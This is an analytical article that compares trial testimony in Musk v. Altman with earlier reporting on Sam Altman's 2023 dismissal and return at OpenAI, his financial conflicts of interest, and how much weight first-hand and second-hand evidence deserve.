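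The directors had an argument for secrecy, since Sutskever feared that Altman would stop the discussions if he found out. But they could, for instance, have put specific allegations to Kwon and asked him what legal advice he had given. Sutskever had suggested in his memo that they might want to speak to certain employees, but he did not know whether anyone had.

This weakens the case against Altman on particular incidents more than on the general loss of trust. Toner and McCauley knew without Murati's screenshots that nobody had told them about ChatGPT. But they relied heavily on two colleagues, who had been talking to each other, for what they knew about the safety review and the treatment of executives.

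### Safety as a motive

The testimony does not support the simplest version of Hao and Warzel's first explanation, in which cautious directors removed a chief executive who was moving too fast. Murati said her criticism was "completely management related", and Toner and McCauley emphasised honesty and oversight.

Safety was still part of why honesty mattered so much to the directors. McCauley testified that doubts about the nonprofit's control over the business were growing just as "the stakes" were "going to get a lot higher". Sutskever connected Altman's conduct to the goal of building safe AGI. A text Murati sent Altman the weekend after the dismissal also suggests that the directors were thinking about more than management. According to Field, she told him that they did not want his "hand on agi". She was reporting other people's views in a crisis, so the phrase may be hers rather than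 the directors'.

Hao and Warzel correctly reported that OpenAI was divided over safety and that Sutskever was worried about it, but they were wrong, or at least premature, to present that division as the main cause of the crisis. Mowshowitz was closer when he argued that the directors acted because Altman had misled them, although he went too far in dismissing the safety explanation as a false narrative.

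### Altman's answers

Altman responded to these accusations on 12 May. Molo first asked whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman said he believed so. He also said the jury should believe his testimony. When asked whether he always told the truth, he said he typically did but had told the occasional lie, according to Daily Journal. This was an ordinary admission, and he did not connect it to any of the incidents the directors had described.

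The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Molo then listed four people who had testified against Altman (Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley) and asked Altman whether he agreed with their assessments. Altman said he was not aware of what they had said, but that he did not agree. When Molo raised McCauley's claim about a toxic culture of lying, Altman said he did "not hear" her testimony, Futurism reported.

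Altman maintained that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". He would not concede that the board had removed him for lying, and attributed his dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

Altman's replies left the specific evidence largely unanswered. His general denials don't establish what Kwon advised about GPT-4 Turbo or who wanted Toner to resign. Molo's questions were often too broad to produce a useful answer, though, and Altman could hardly have accepted the accusations during a trial over his own job. Altman's lawyers later filed a brief accusing Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", Tech Brew reported. That was a fair description of some of the questions, including those about complaints from people at Altman's earlier companies, but less fair to the four witnesses, who testified under oath and answered questions from OpenAI's lawyers.

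### The WilmerHale review

Altman's phrase about a breakdown in trust is almost the same as one OpenAI used on 8 March 2024, when it published a short summary of WilmerHale's investigation. The law firm had interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The firm found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion when they dismissed Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

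According to the summary, the board dismissed Altman because its relationship with him had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. The summary also criticised the directors for acting without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond.

Much of this agrees with the later testimony. Toner confirmed the criticism of the process, and the directors described a loss of trust. But OpenAI did not say in the summary whether Altman had lied to the directors, which was the most important question. The published wording is consistent with a loss of trust caused by either misunderstanding or deception.

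OpenAI's new board released the summary as it announced that Altman would rejoin the directors, so it had a strong interest in closing the matter. Zilis testified that her greatest concern about the aftermath was that, in her view, the investigators had not told the public what really happened. Sutskever, whom the investigators had interviewed, was less critical. He said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, the directors who oversaw the review, but that he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

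The trial could not show what WilmerHale concluded about particular incidents, such as the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, because the judge kept the firm's findings from the jury. According to Farrow and Marantz, the firm produced no written report. If they are right, its notes and interview records would be the only way to learn those conclusions.

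## What did the record add about the five days between Altman's dismissal and return?

The trial record adds what people said in private during the five days, mostly in texts that Altman and Murati exchanged with each other and with Microsoft's executives. Much of the crisis had already played out in public. OpenAI announced the dismissal in a blog post, executives took sides on X, and employees posted hearts there to call for Altman's return.

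GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 of the documents in early 2026, cautioned that the latest batch was a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. The texts also come mainly from people who wanted Altman back. The best evidence of the directors' thinking is testimony they gave about two years later.

### Friday 17 November: the dismissal

Field reported that on Thursday 16 November the four directors signed the document removing Altman and naming Murati interim chief executive. They told Murati that night. On Friday she called Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors spoke to Altman. Neither Microsoft executive had heard of the decision before her call.

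In an email to colleagues on Sunday morning, Scott wrote that Murati "sounded like she had been run over by a truck" on the call. That is only his impression of her voice, but it suggests that she had not expected her complaints about Altman to end this way. Internal Tech Emails published the email's opening lines in *The fate of civilization is at stake* in February 2026, and *Why Sam Altman was fired*, an article on an Indian trade website, gives the full text.

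According to Scott's timeline, the directors told Altman at noon that he was fired, removed Brockman from the board and immediately published their blog post. Brockman resigned that day, and by night Pachocki and a handful of others had also resigned.

On the Saturday after Altman's dismissal, Fortune (2023) reported that angry investors were pressing for his return and that the cause was still unclear. Both points hold up. GeekWire reported from the trial that even Nadella testified he never got a specific explanation beyond the board's public statement.

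### The weekend: Microsoft's offer and the talks with Anthropic

Nadella texted Altman at 7:42 on Saturday morning, asking to talk and saying, "I have one idea." That evening he forwarded a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, who said the company had prepared a new subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc. and could file the papers on Monday. Smith offered to "support Sam in whatever way is needed", and Altman replied "kk".

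Nadella later confirmed in his deposition that Microsoft had estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and the shares they had not yet earned. The subsidiary's name, the timing and the estimate were new when GeekWire published them.

They also help to explain a report that soon proved premature. In *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*, Meyer (2023) reported on Monday that Altman and Brockman "now work for Microsoft". This was reasonable, since Nadella had announced on Sunday night that they would join, but Altman was still negotiating his return to OpenAI. Nadella testified that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing". He most feared that they and their colleagues would go to a competitor. According to Courthouse News, he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or working for Google or Musk.

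The offer was a fallback, but it put pressure on the board because it gave the whole staff another place to work. Toner testified that it "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission, California Insider reported. She is the best witness to the offer's effect on the board because she was one of the directors who had to decide.

The directors also briefly considered a merger with Anthropic. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the AI industry lost* (2026) said the trial had confirmed earlier reports that the two companies discussed one. The most detailed account is in Sutskever's deposition, which had been public since November 2025. He testified that the proposal was for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had initiated it. Toner told the other directors about the proposal on a call that Saturday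 or Sunday, and they then had a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela.

Anthropic's side was excited but raised practical obstacles, which Sutskever could not identify, and the talks ended almost at once. He had been "very unhappy" about the idea but remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. His account is good evidence that the talks took place, because he was on both calls. It is weaker evidence of how enthusiastic each director was, because he was recalling two-year-old impressions of people he had broken with within days.

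Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, tried to connect Toner to Anthropic. She asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and its link to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. Such a connection might explain how the two sides came to talk so quickly, but it is not evidence that Toner voted to remove Altman for Anthropic's benefit.

### Sunday 19 November: "Directionally very bad"

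Altman and Murati exchanged 78 texts over 14 hours on Sunday and Monday. Altman told her that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration". He said that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it would not work and that they needed to prepare a "plan b". So at least one of the directors who had dismissed Altman was looking for a compromise.

Murati was also talking to the directors. When Altman asked her to "indicate directionally good or bad", adding that Nadella and others were anxious, she answered, "Directionally very bad." The exchange became a meme, and Big Technology noted that people had made songs about it.

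The messages that followed give more detail about the negotiation. Altman asked to join the meeting, and Murati said the board did not want him there. Axios described him as pleading repeatedly to attend board meetings. He offered to "just walk away if that helps" and worried that the directors might be preparing "crazy lawsuits" against him. Murati told him the directors had taken her through "all the reasons" he could not be chief executive.

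Altman asked why, in that case, they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back", which was his own description of the talks. The directors said in a statement that Sunday that the board "firmly stands by its decision". Murati texted Nadella that she was "not putting my name on this", or words very close to it.

Murati then told Altman that the directors wanted a new chief executive in place "tonight", and that it would not be her. She called their choice "rando twitch guy", meaning Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Field puts the exchange at around 2:30 on Monday morning, but the time stamps may be in Coordinated Universal Time, which would make it about 6:30 on Sunday evening in California. The earlier time fits better, since Shear had replaced Murati by Sunday night.

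Shear's appointment became public almost immediately, and Toner announced it to the staff on Slack (Exhibit 1049). The texts also show that Murati warned Altman before it took effect and hoped Nadella could "help undo this". They indicate that she had already rehired Altman and that D'Angelo knew. If so, she had used the authority the directors gave her to reverse their decision, which would explain why they hurried to replace her. The reported evidence does not show why they chose Shear or whom else they considered.

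### Monday 20 November: the employees' letter and Sutskever's reversal

In an open letter, employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless every director resigned (Exhibit 1046). Synthedia's *Timeline of the 106-Hour OpenAI Saga, Altman Will Return, New Board Formed* reports 505 signatures from a staff of 700. Field reports more than 750 signatures within days, so the staff figure of 700 was probably too low.

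The letter was well known long before the trial, but the public did not know that Altman had asked Murati whether it was time to send it. She replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". She was the first to sign it, and she called it "our petition" in a text to Scott.

Altman, whose job depended on the letter, had discussed its timing with the interim chief executive. This makes the letter look less spontaneous than it did in 2023, but it does not show that the signatures were insincere. Scott had written on Sunday morning that a "whole horde" of researchers were contacting Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. Many employees also had shares at stake in a company that seemed close to collapse.

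The letter's signatories accused the directors of replacing Murati "against the best interests of the company". But Toner testified that Murati had told the directors she did not want the interim job unless they could "legitimize" the dismissal.

Sutskever also signed, three days after helping to remove Altman. Newspapers at the time reported his signature and public regret, but not his reasoning in any detail. According to Ortutay and O'Brien, he explained in court that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

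In his deposition, Sutskever described a meeting at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but at that moment his answer was "definitely" no.

Sutskever also had a large stake in OpenAI, which Heath reported as $4 billion in vested shares when the board dismissed Altman. Musk's lawyer asked whether, that Saturday, he had worried about losing his equity, and he said he had not. His own lawyer stopped him from putting a value on it. This evidence doesn't rule out a financial motive, but his stated reason fits his opposition to the Anthropic merger, which would also have ended OpenAI as he knew it. He stood by the memo when he testified in 2026, so he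 seems to have changed his mind much more about what removing Altman would do to OpenAI than about Altman himself.

### Tuesday 21 November: choosing a new board

Newspapers reported the outcome of Tuesday's negotiations within hours. The trial exhibits added a text thread in which Altman discussed possible directors with Nadella, Scott and Smith. The court released the thread before the trial with the names of the unsuccessful candidates blacked out. The names became public on 11 May 2026, when Nadella testified.

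Scott's "strong, strong no" referred to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. Nadella objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, and acknowledged in court that this was because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the former head of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board.

GeekWire called this "something closer to a shadow veto". Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Larry Summers's appointment partly supports him. Smith thought Summers "so mercurial" that choosing him was too risky, but Summers became a director anyway. But Altman asked the Microsoft executives whether they could "live with it", and Nadella asked to call Summers that night. Microsoft's executives were vetting candidates in private, although the company had no seat on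 the nonprofit's board and no formal say in who sat there.

Altman himself proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with Taylor handling the investigation into the dismissal. Smith warned him, "Your future would be decided by Larry." Altman replied that he would accept Summers "given my conversations with him". He had therefore helped choose the people who would investigate him, and had already spoken to one of them. This is a reason for caution about the review that later cleared the way for him to rejoin the board, though it does not prove they went easy on him, and D'Angelo had voted for his removal.

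OpenAI announced his return that night. The next day, *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* (Meyer, 2023) reported that Toner and McCauley were off the board and that Altman faced an internal investigation. Nadella's testimony supports the headline, since he had preferred all along to keep OpenAI intact. OpenAI later announced Murati's return as chief technology officer, and Altman wrote in the same announcement that he harboured "zero ill will" towards Sutskever.

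### Murati's two roles

Field thought Murati's documents made her story more confusing, because Murati had complained about Altman and then worked for his return. The Sunday texts Field quotes add to the confusion, because in them Murati relayed the board's "reasons" to Altman without telling him that some of the evidence had come from her.

Toner called Murati "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive", and said she was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" without realising "that she was the wind". Toner had reason to resent Murati, having lost her board seat partly because Murati would not defend the decision to dismiss Altman. "Passive" also poorly describes Murati's conduct by Sunday, when she was working hard for Altman's side.

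Murati's clearest reason at the time for supporting Altman's return is in a text from Monday. She asked Nadella for a public statement that would bring the team together, because it was "very important that we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon" (Hassabis at Google DeepMind and Musk at xAI). Murati testified that she had been asking Altman to "lead with clarity" and stop undermining her, but Field does not quote her explaining under oath why she supported his return.

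None of this conflicts with her complaints about his management. But she did not tell the staff about her own part in the board's decision, which is harder to defend, particularly because the letter presented her as someone the directors had wronged.

### The explanations of 2023

Early reports often put Sutskever at the centre of the dismissal. Scott did too in his Sunday email, where he gave two causes: research and product teams were competing for GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, and Altman had promoted Pachocki, who used to work for Sutskever, to lead the main research on new models. Scott thought Sutskever had taken this very badly and had found inexperienced directors who were easy to persuade.

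Internal Tech Emails titled the email "Why the OpenAI board really fired Sam Altman", which gives it too much authority. Scott learned of the dismissal only minutes before Altman did, so he had no first-hand knowledge of the directors' discussions. He also favoured Altman, writing that Altman had made "the right choice" about Pachocki. The email is better evidence of what Microsoft's leaders believed as they decided to back Altman than of why the board fired him. Nadella still spoke in court of possible "jealousies" in 2026.

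Personal rivalry may have played some part, but Sutskever did not act alone. Murati supplied much of his evidence, and three other directors signed the dismissal with him. Hagey's 2025 account had already covered much of this. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarised that account as saying that Murati, Toner and Sutskever had all begun to document Altman's conduct.

The trial evidence offers almost no support for another theory, that the board voted to dismiss Altman because of Q* (pronounced "Q star"), an OpenAI research project. Some readers drew that conclusion from news reports at the end of the week, which said that researchers had warned the board about a powerful discovery. None of the reasons the directors gave under oath involved a research result, and the sections of Sutskever's memo that lawyers read to him were about how Altman treated people.

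Scott's remark that Pachocki had made "stunning progress" in the previous few weeks is the closest thing to a reference to the project. Scott did not name the work, and he mentioned it to explain Sutskever's jealousy, not any alarm about safety. The project could have worried individual researchers without affecting the vote, and the reported testimony does not settle whether a warning ever reached the directors.

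The record gives more support to the idea of a plain split between safety and commerce, but not all of the week's events fit it. Scott confirmed that researchers and product staff were at odds, as Hao and Warzel had reported, though he described a fight over chips. The other directors' interest in a merger with Anthropic suggests that they cared more about who controlled the technology than about keeping the business going. Yet Sutskever, whom Hao and Warzel had presented as the director most worried about OpenAI's mission, opposed the merger and then signed the letter calling for Altman's return.

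## Did the record bear out earlier reports about Altman's financial interests?

*Sam Altman's side hustles blur the line*, a *Wall Street Journal* article published shortly before the trial, reported that the directors who dismissed Altman also knew little about his personal investments and worried that some might conflict with his job. In court, Musk's lawyers gave figures for many of those investments, and Altman had to explain under oath how he had handled them. Several of the figures were new, though most of the conflicts the lawyers raised were already known.

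### The OpenAI Startup Fund

OpenAI launched the Startup Fund in late 2021 to invest in other AI companies. By May 2023, Microsoft and other outside investors had committed $175 million to it. The fund backed companies such as Descript, which makes video-editing software, and Harvey, which makes software for lawyers. In February 2024, Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* reported from securities filings that Altman, not OpenAI or its nonprofit, was the fund's legal owner.

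An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the easiest way to start quickly had been "to put it in Sam's name", and that the company had always intended this to be temporary. Axios pointed out that the arrangement had lasted well over a year. OpenAI did not answer when Axios asked whether any contract would have stopped Altman from keeping the fund if his 2023 dismissal had stood.

Two weeks later, Fortune's *How much is OpenAI billionaire Sam Altman worth* (2024) reported that filings showed Altman owned more than 75 percent of the fund. Another OpenAI spokesperson, Steve Sharpe, said Altman would receive no financial benefit from it. Altman gave up ownership and control that spring. Inquirer Business' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* (2024) traced the change to a filing of 29 March. The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund* named the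 new manager as Ian Hathaway, who had helped run the fund since 2021. By then the fund had more than $325 million in gross assets.

Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund. *Helen Toner, ex-board member of OpenAI, alleges Sam Altman didn't inform* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2024) quotes her as saying he "constantly was claiming to be an independent board member with no financial interest".

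Pretrial testimony supports her account of what the directors knew. Rude Vulture's *Open AI CEO Claimed He was Doing It Because He loves it* quotes a deposition in which a witness, whom the site does not name, said that entrepreneurs and investors at a gathering had questioned D'Angelo about possible conflicts of interest. The witness said D'Angelo contacted other directors, and in the discussion that followed "we learned that Sam was the owner of the fund".

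The witness's use of "we" suggests a board member. If it was Toner, she was repeating under oath what she had said on a podcast, but McCauley or Sutskever would be a second source for the claim. Either way, the testimony adds a detail that D'Angelo could confirm or deny. The site's headline says Altman "secretly owned" the fund, which is too strong because Axios found his ownership in public filings. Still, directors should be told who owns a fund named after their company, rather than having to learn it from strangers at a party.

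Toner's complaint that Altman had a financial interest is harder to assess. If OpenAI is right that he stood to gain nothing from the fund, owning it gave him power over its investments but no share of the profits. Coverage of the trial mentions no evidence that he made money from it. The online assessment *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* argued that everyone knew Altman was an active investor with indirect interests in OpenAI's success, so she presumably meant direct ones. On that reading, her evidence shows that Altman failed to tell the board something important, but not that he lied about profiting from OpenAI.

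### His stakes in companies that dealt with OpenAI

*The Wall Street Journal* investigated Altman's stakes in OpenAI's business partners in 2024. It reported that some of the directors who dismissed him felt he had disclosed too little about his start-ups for them to tell how he might benefit from deals he pursued for OpenAI. The newspaper also found that he had pledged start-up shares as security for a JPMorgan line of credit, which he used to invest in more companies.

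In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal added two specific cases. Altman had asked OpenAI to lead a funding round for Helion Energy, which was trying to build a nuclear fusion power plant and counted him among its largest investors. Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026) put the proposed investment at about $500 million. OpenAI refused to invest but agreed to a deal giving it the right to buy Helion's electricity, and Helion then used that deal to attract other investors. Altman had also sought OpenAI's backing for Stoke Space, a rocket company in which he held shares through his family office.

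On 12 May Molo showed the court a list of nine companies that had done business with OpenAI and in which Altman had invested. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) reported the main holdings, valued at 31 December 2025:

- Helion, about $1.7 billion
- Stripe, a payments company, $633 million
- Retro Biosciences, which is developing anti-ageing drugs, $258 million
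- Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, $3.2 million
- Reddit, the social media site, nothing, because he had sold his shares by then

The other four were the software companies Lattice and Software Applications, the device maker Humane, and Formation Bio, which uses AI to develop drugs.

The first three holdings alone come to about $2.5 billion, so the list confirms the *Journal*'s general finding and supports Seetharaman's description of investments worth "billions". Helion accounts for about two-thirds of the total, which means much of the potential conflict comes from one company. The value of that stake is uncertain because Helion has no revenue, and its $5.4 billion valuation comes from a private funding round, announced in January 2025, in which Altman took part.

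Cerebras is a much weaker example. OpenAI agreed in 2026 to buy computing power from the company in a deal that The American Bazaar valued at more than $10 billion. But $3.2 million is a tiny part of Altman's fortune, which Forbes estimated at $4 billion, and is unlikely to have affected a contract of that size.

The list probably understates the number of possible conflicts, because it covers only companies that had done business with OpenAI. Stoke Space is not on it. Such a list also would not capture the *Journal*'s report that Altman had asked the Japanese investment group SoftBank to put money into Helion while SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. The *Journal* attributed that claim to one unnamed person, and the reported testimony neither supports nor contradicts it.

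### What Altman meant by recusal

Altman told the court that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and had recused himself where appropriate. When Molo asked what recusal had meant in the case of Helion, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", as GeekWire reported from the court's audio stream. He said he had not signed OpenAI's first agreement with Helion, in 2024, and had been "recused from it on both sides".

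But Altman also testified that he had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and had vouched for it as a good deal. At the time he was Helion's chairman and owned a large part of it, having invested $375 million in 2021 alone. So he helped bring about the deal, though he stayed out of the final decision. This is the most useful thing the trial added on Helion, because most people would take "recused" to mean he had played no part at all. It also makes the *Journal*'s report about the funding round more plausible, since he had promoted Helion to OpenAI before.

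Altman had some reasonable points in his defence. OpenAI has never bought or received any power from Helion, and he described the 2024 agreement as a way to have the opportunity to do so later. He left Helion's board in March 2026, when the companies were exploring a larger deal. A Helion spokesperson said he left to allow future partnerships. Altman said he knew of a second agreement that month but not its details. But he acknowledged that he spent "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, and he had previously done this while chairing a company that hoped to sell energy.

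His explanation of his role in the Reddit deal is less convincing. In May 2024 OpenAI agreed to use Reddit's content, in a deal that GeekWire valued at $200 million. Altman's shares had been worth more than $600 million when Reddit went public earlier that year, and Molo said Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations. Altman replied that the deal had come out of mediation, under threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he knew most about it. He said that other people were in the room and that the board would approve any final terms. He called this arrangement "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

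A board can properly let a conflicted executive negotiate if it knows about the conflict and makes the final decision. That is board oversight, and calling it a recusal is misleading. OpenAI's directors could approve or reject the terms Altman brought them, but they could not easily tell whether someone without Reddit shares would have got better ones.

Whether Altman disclosed his conflicts depends partly on which board he was dealing with. Taylor testified that Altman had sent a note setting out his conflicts before the board updated its policy on them, Seetharaman reported. Taylor had first-hand knowledge of the board that took over after the dismissal, but not of what Altman had told Toner and her colleagues in earlier years, so his testimony does not contradict their complaint. The new board also created an audit committee to review conflicts, according to the *Journal*, but it never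 published the details of its stricter policy, so outsiders cannot check whether the Reddit and Helion arrangements would meet it.

Politicians had begun asking about Altman's financial interests before he testified. On 8 May the House Oversight Committee asked him for documents, citing Helion and the risk that charitable funds could raise the value of companies in which an executive had an interest. Ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look closely at OpenAI's filings before the company sold shares to the public. Neither group had found that Altman broke any rule.

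### "I have no equity in OpenAI"

In May 2023 Altman testified under oath to a Senate committee about how to regulate AI. Senator John Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money. Altman said no, adding, "I'm paid enough for health insurance, I have no equity in OpenAI."

Altman had been saying much the same in private. TechYes' *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial* (2026), a copy of The Verge's list of exhibits, includes an August 2018 email in which Altman told Musk that his "current thought" was to take no equity (Exhibit 236). He liked being "completely unconflicted" but said he might want equity if OpenAI built something valuable that was not AGI. In October 2022, after Musk complained about OpenAI's $20 billion valuation, Altman texted him that he had "no equity" and never had (Exhibit 296).

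Questioned by Molo, Altman agreed that he had an indirect interest in OpenAI through a fund run by Y Combinator, his former incubator, and had not mentioned it to the Senate. He said it was "well understood" what it meant to be "a passive owner of many venture funds", according to PoweredByAI's *Who trusts Sam Altman*, which reproduces a TechCrunch report. Molo asked whether he had thought Senator Kennedy was "a very sophisticated investor".

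Altman's stake was already known before he admitted to it in his testimony. The AI researcher Gary Marcus had written about it in December 2023, as Gruber (2026) recalled a week before Altman testified. The unnamed witness quoted by Rude Vulture said OpenAI's website had mentioned it "for as long as I can remember", though the witness did not recall when Altman first told the board. *Memes on his phone! Sam Altmans trial testimony takes a turn*, a Mashable article reposted by iWired News, said that Altman had made the admission "for the first time ever", which may be true of his own public statements under oath.

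Altman's answer to Kennedy was literally accurate if "equity" means shares held in his own name, but it was incomplete. When asked whether he was making money, he volunteered the remark about equity, and most listeners would have concluded that he had no financial stake in OpenAI's success. His explanation might satisfy another venture investor, but he was speaking to senators and a television audience. The website disclosure makes it harder to argue that he was trying to keep the interest secret.

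Nobody has published a reliable figure for what the interest is worth. Marcus thought in 2023 that it might be tens of millions of dollars. Gruber heard from one unnamed source that Y Combinator owned about 0.6 percent of OpenAI, which would be worth over $5 billion at the company's 2026 valuation of $852 billion. Altman owns only part of a fund that holds some of that stake, so his share could be far smaller.

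Gruber was more concerned about Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, whom Farrow and Marantz quoted several times on whether Altman could be trusted. Graham may himself have a very large sum at stake in OpenAI, and Gruber thought *The New Yorker* should have told readers so. The criticism is fair, but it applies mainly to Graham's value as a character witness and hardly at all to the internal documents.

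### Brockman's stake

Brockman testified on 4 May that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money, according to AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). The stake is about 3.5 percent of the company and is worth more than ten times the holdings on Altman's list. Its value was previously unknown, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026). Molo asked why he had not given most of the stake to the nonprofit, and Brockman maintained that the mission came first.

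Brockman becomes richer when OpenAI does, but most of Altman's known wealth is in other companies, some of which gain when OpenAI signs a contract with them. The *Journal* noted that the boards of public companies usually bar top executives from large outside holdings and pay them partly in shares, so that they benefit when the company does well. Altman told Musk in 2018 that going without equity would leave him unconflicted, but given what else he owned, it may have left him conflicted.

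Khaleej Times reported that Brockman also disclosed a stake in Helion and shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, and that he had held the Cerebras shares at times when OpenAI was discussing buying the company. Birchall had warned Musk by email in 2017 that Brockman's share of Altman's family office might give him "a greater allegiance to Sam". Musk forwarded the message to Brockman with two question marks. When a lawyer raised the question of loyalty in court, Brockman answered, "I don't know I would say it quite like that."

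These ties matter for Altman's account of recusal because, if he left a decision about Helion to Brockman, the person deciding would also have had money in the company. The reported testimony does not show who made that decision for OpenAI in 2024.

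## How far does sworn evidence strengthen the earlier reporting?

Sworn testimony strengthened the earlier reporting most where the witness had taken part in the event. Toner's account of her conversations with Murati, for example, gave the *New York Times* story of March 2024 a named, first-hand source. The oath made much less difference where a witness repeated what a colleague had said, as several did when discussing Altman.

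### What an oath adds

A reader who knows a witness's name can ask whether she was present for the events she describes and what she had to gain. Murati, for example, runs a competitor of OpenAI, and readers could not have taken that into account if she had spoken anonymously. She also risked prosecution for perjury, which carries up to five years in federal prison, if she deliberately lied under oath about something that mattered to the case. An anonymous source who lies to a reporter risks little more than losing the reporter's trust.

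Questioning by the other side probably strengthens the evidence more than either does. A reporter can press a source in private, but readers seldom see the questions or learn which ones the source avoided. Sutskever had to tell OpenAI's lawyer, on the record, which parts of his memo he had never checked.

Lawyers can also compare two sworn answers. According to live coverage by Lopatto and Field (2026), Molo accused Altman of lying about Musk's wish to fold OpenAI into Tesla, because Altman had said in his deposition that he was not sure about it. Altman asked to see an earlier part of the transcript for context, and Molo refused. The exchange may have hurt Altman with the jury, but it matters little to the history because Musk's own February 2018 email endorsing the Tesla plan is better evidence than either of Altman's answers.

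Perjury law does not punish bad memory or honest mistakes. Lopatto included "I don't recall" in a mock drinking game of phrases repeated at the trial. A witness can also testify truthfully that she was told something, even if what she was told was false.

According to The Ringer's *Do You Always Tell the Truth?*, Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors at the start that if they thought part of a witness's testimony was untrue, they could reject all of it or only that part. The second approach suits Sutskever's deposition, in which he moved within minutes from what Altman had told him personally to stories about companies where he himself had never worked.

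### One complaint, several accounts

Hagey, Hao, Farrow and Marantz, and the former directors broadly agree about how Altman behaved before the dismissal, but their accounts are not fully separate confirmations because much of the agreement traces back to Murati and Sutskever. Murati supplied most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo. Toner and the other independent directors received the memo before they voted, and Farrow and Marantz later obtained it. They also interviewed at least one director who had received it.

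So a single complaint from Murati could appear in the memo, a director's testimony, a book and a magazine even if no one else had seen what happened. Each writer might have checked it carefully with several people who had all heard it from her.

Eddy's questions to Sutskever make it possible to trace several of the memo's statements:

| Statement in the memo | Where Sutskever got it | Who else could have confirmed it |
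|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Murati, who cited a colleague, Brad Lightcap | Lightcap and Y Combinator's partners |
| Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | Brockman |
| Altman set Daniela Amodei and Murati against each other | Murati | Amodei |
| Altman retaliated after Murati gave him feedback | Screenshots from Murati | Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between the two |
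| Altman told Sutskever and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run | His own experience | Pachocki |

When Eddy asked why he had not spoken to the people named in the memo, Sutskever said it had not occurred to him. Murati later testified first-hand about the GPT-4 Turbo safety review, but she could not do so about Y Combinator or Stripe, where she had never worked.

Some of the case against Altman does not depend on Murati, such as the directors' complaint about the ChatGPT launch and the notes Amodei wrote years before Sutskever's memo. When people reach a similar opinion of someone from separate knowledge of separate incidents, their agreement is much stronger evidence than if they had relied on the same source.

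Documents written at the time, such as Murati's 2022 critique and the Sutskever memo, help in a different way, because nobody can have invented them afterwards to explain the dismissal. But not everything in the memo is equally reliable. The screenshots show what people wrote, while the text around them gives Sutskever's beliefs, and in places he was repeating a story that had already passed through two other people.

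### Y Combinator and Stripe

One of those stories is on the memo's second page, where Sutskever wrote that Altman "was pushed out from YC for similar behaviors" (YC is Y Combinator, which Altman ran until 2019). He added that Altman had created chaos there, started lots of new projects and pitted people against each other.

Sutskever testified that this came only from Murati, who had told him about a conversation with Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. Sutskever did not ask Lightcap whether he had said it or how he knew. The story had passed through at least three people by the time the directors read it.

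The claim about Brockman had even weaker support. Sutskever wrote that it was his "understanding" that Brockman had essentially been fired from Stripe, where he was chief technology officer before he co-founded OpenAI. Murati was again the source, and Sutskever's answers don't indicate where she got the information. He had not tried to verify it with Brockman. "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," he said. The two men had worked together for almost eight years, so Sutskever could easily have asked, though the question might have revealed what he was preparing.

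A few minutes later, when Eddy turned to the safety review, Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". She asked whether relying on second-hand knowledge had been a mistake. He stopped short of saying so, answering that such knowledge could be very useful but was "an invitation for further investigation". By that standard, the Y Combinator passage gave the directors a reason to call Y Combinator, but not yet a reason to dismiss anyone.

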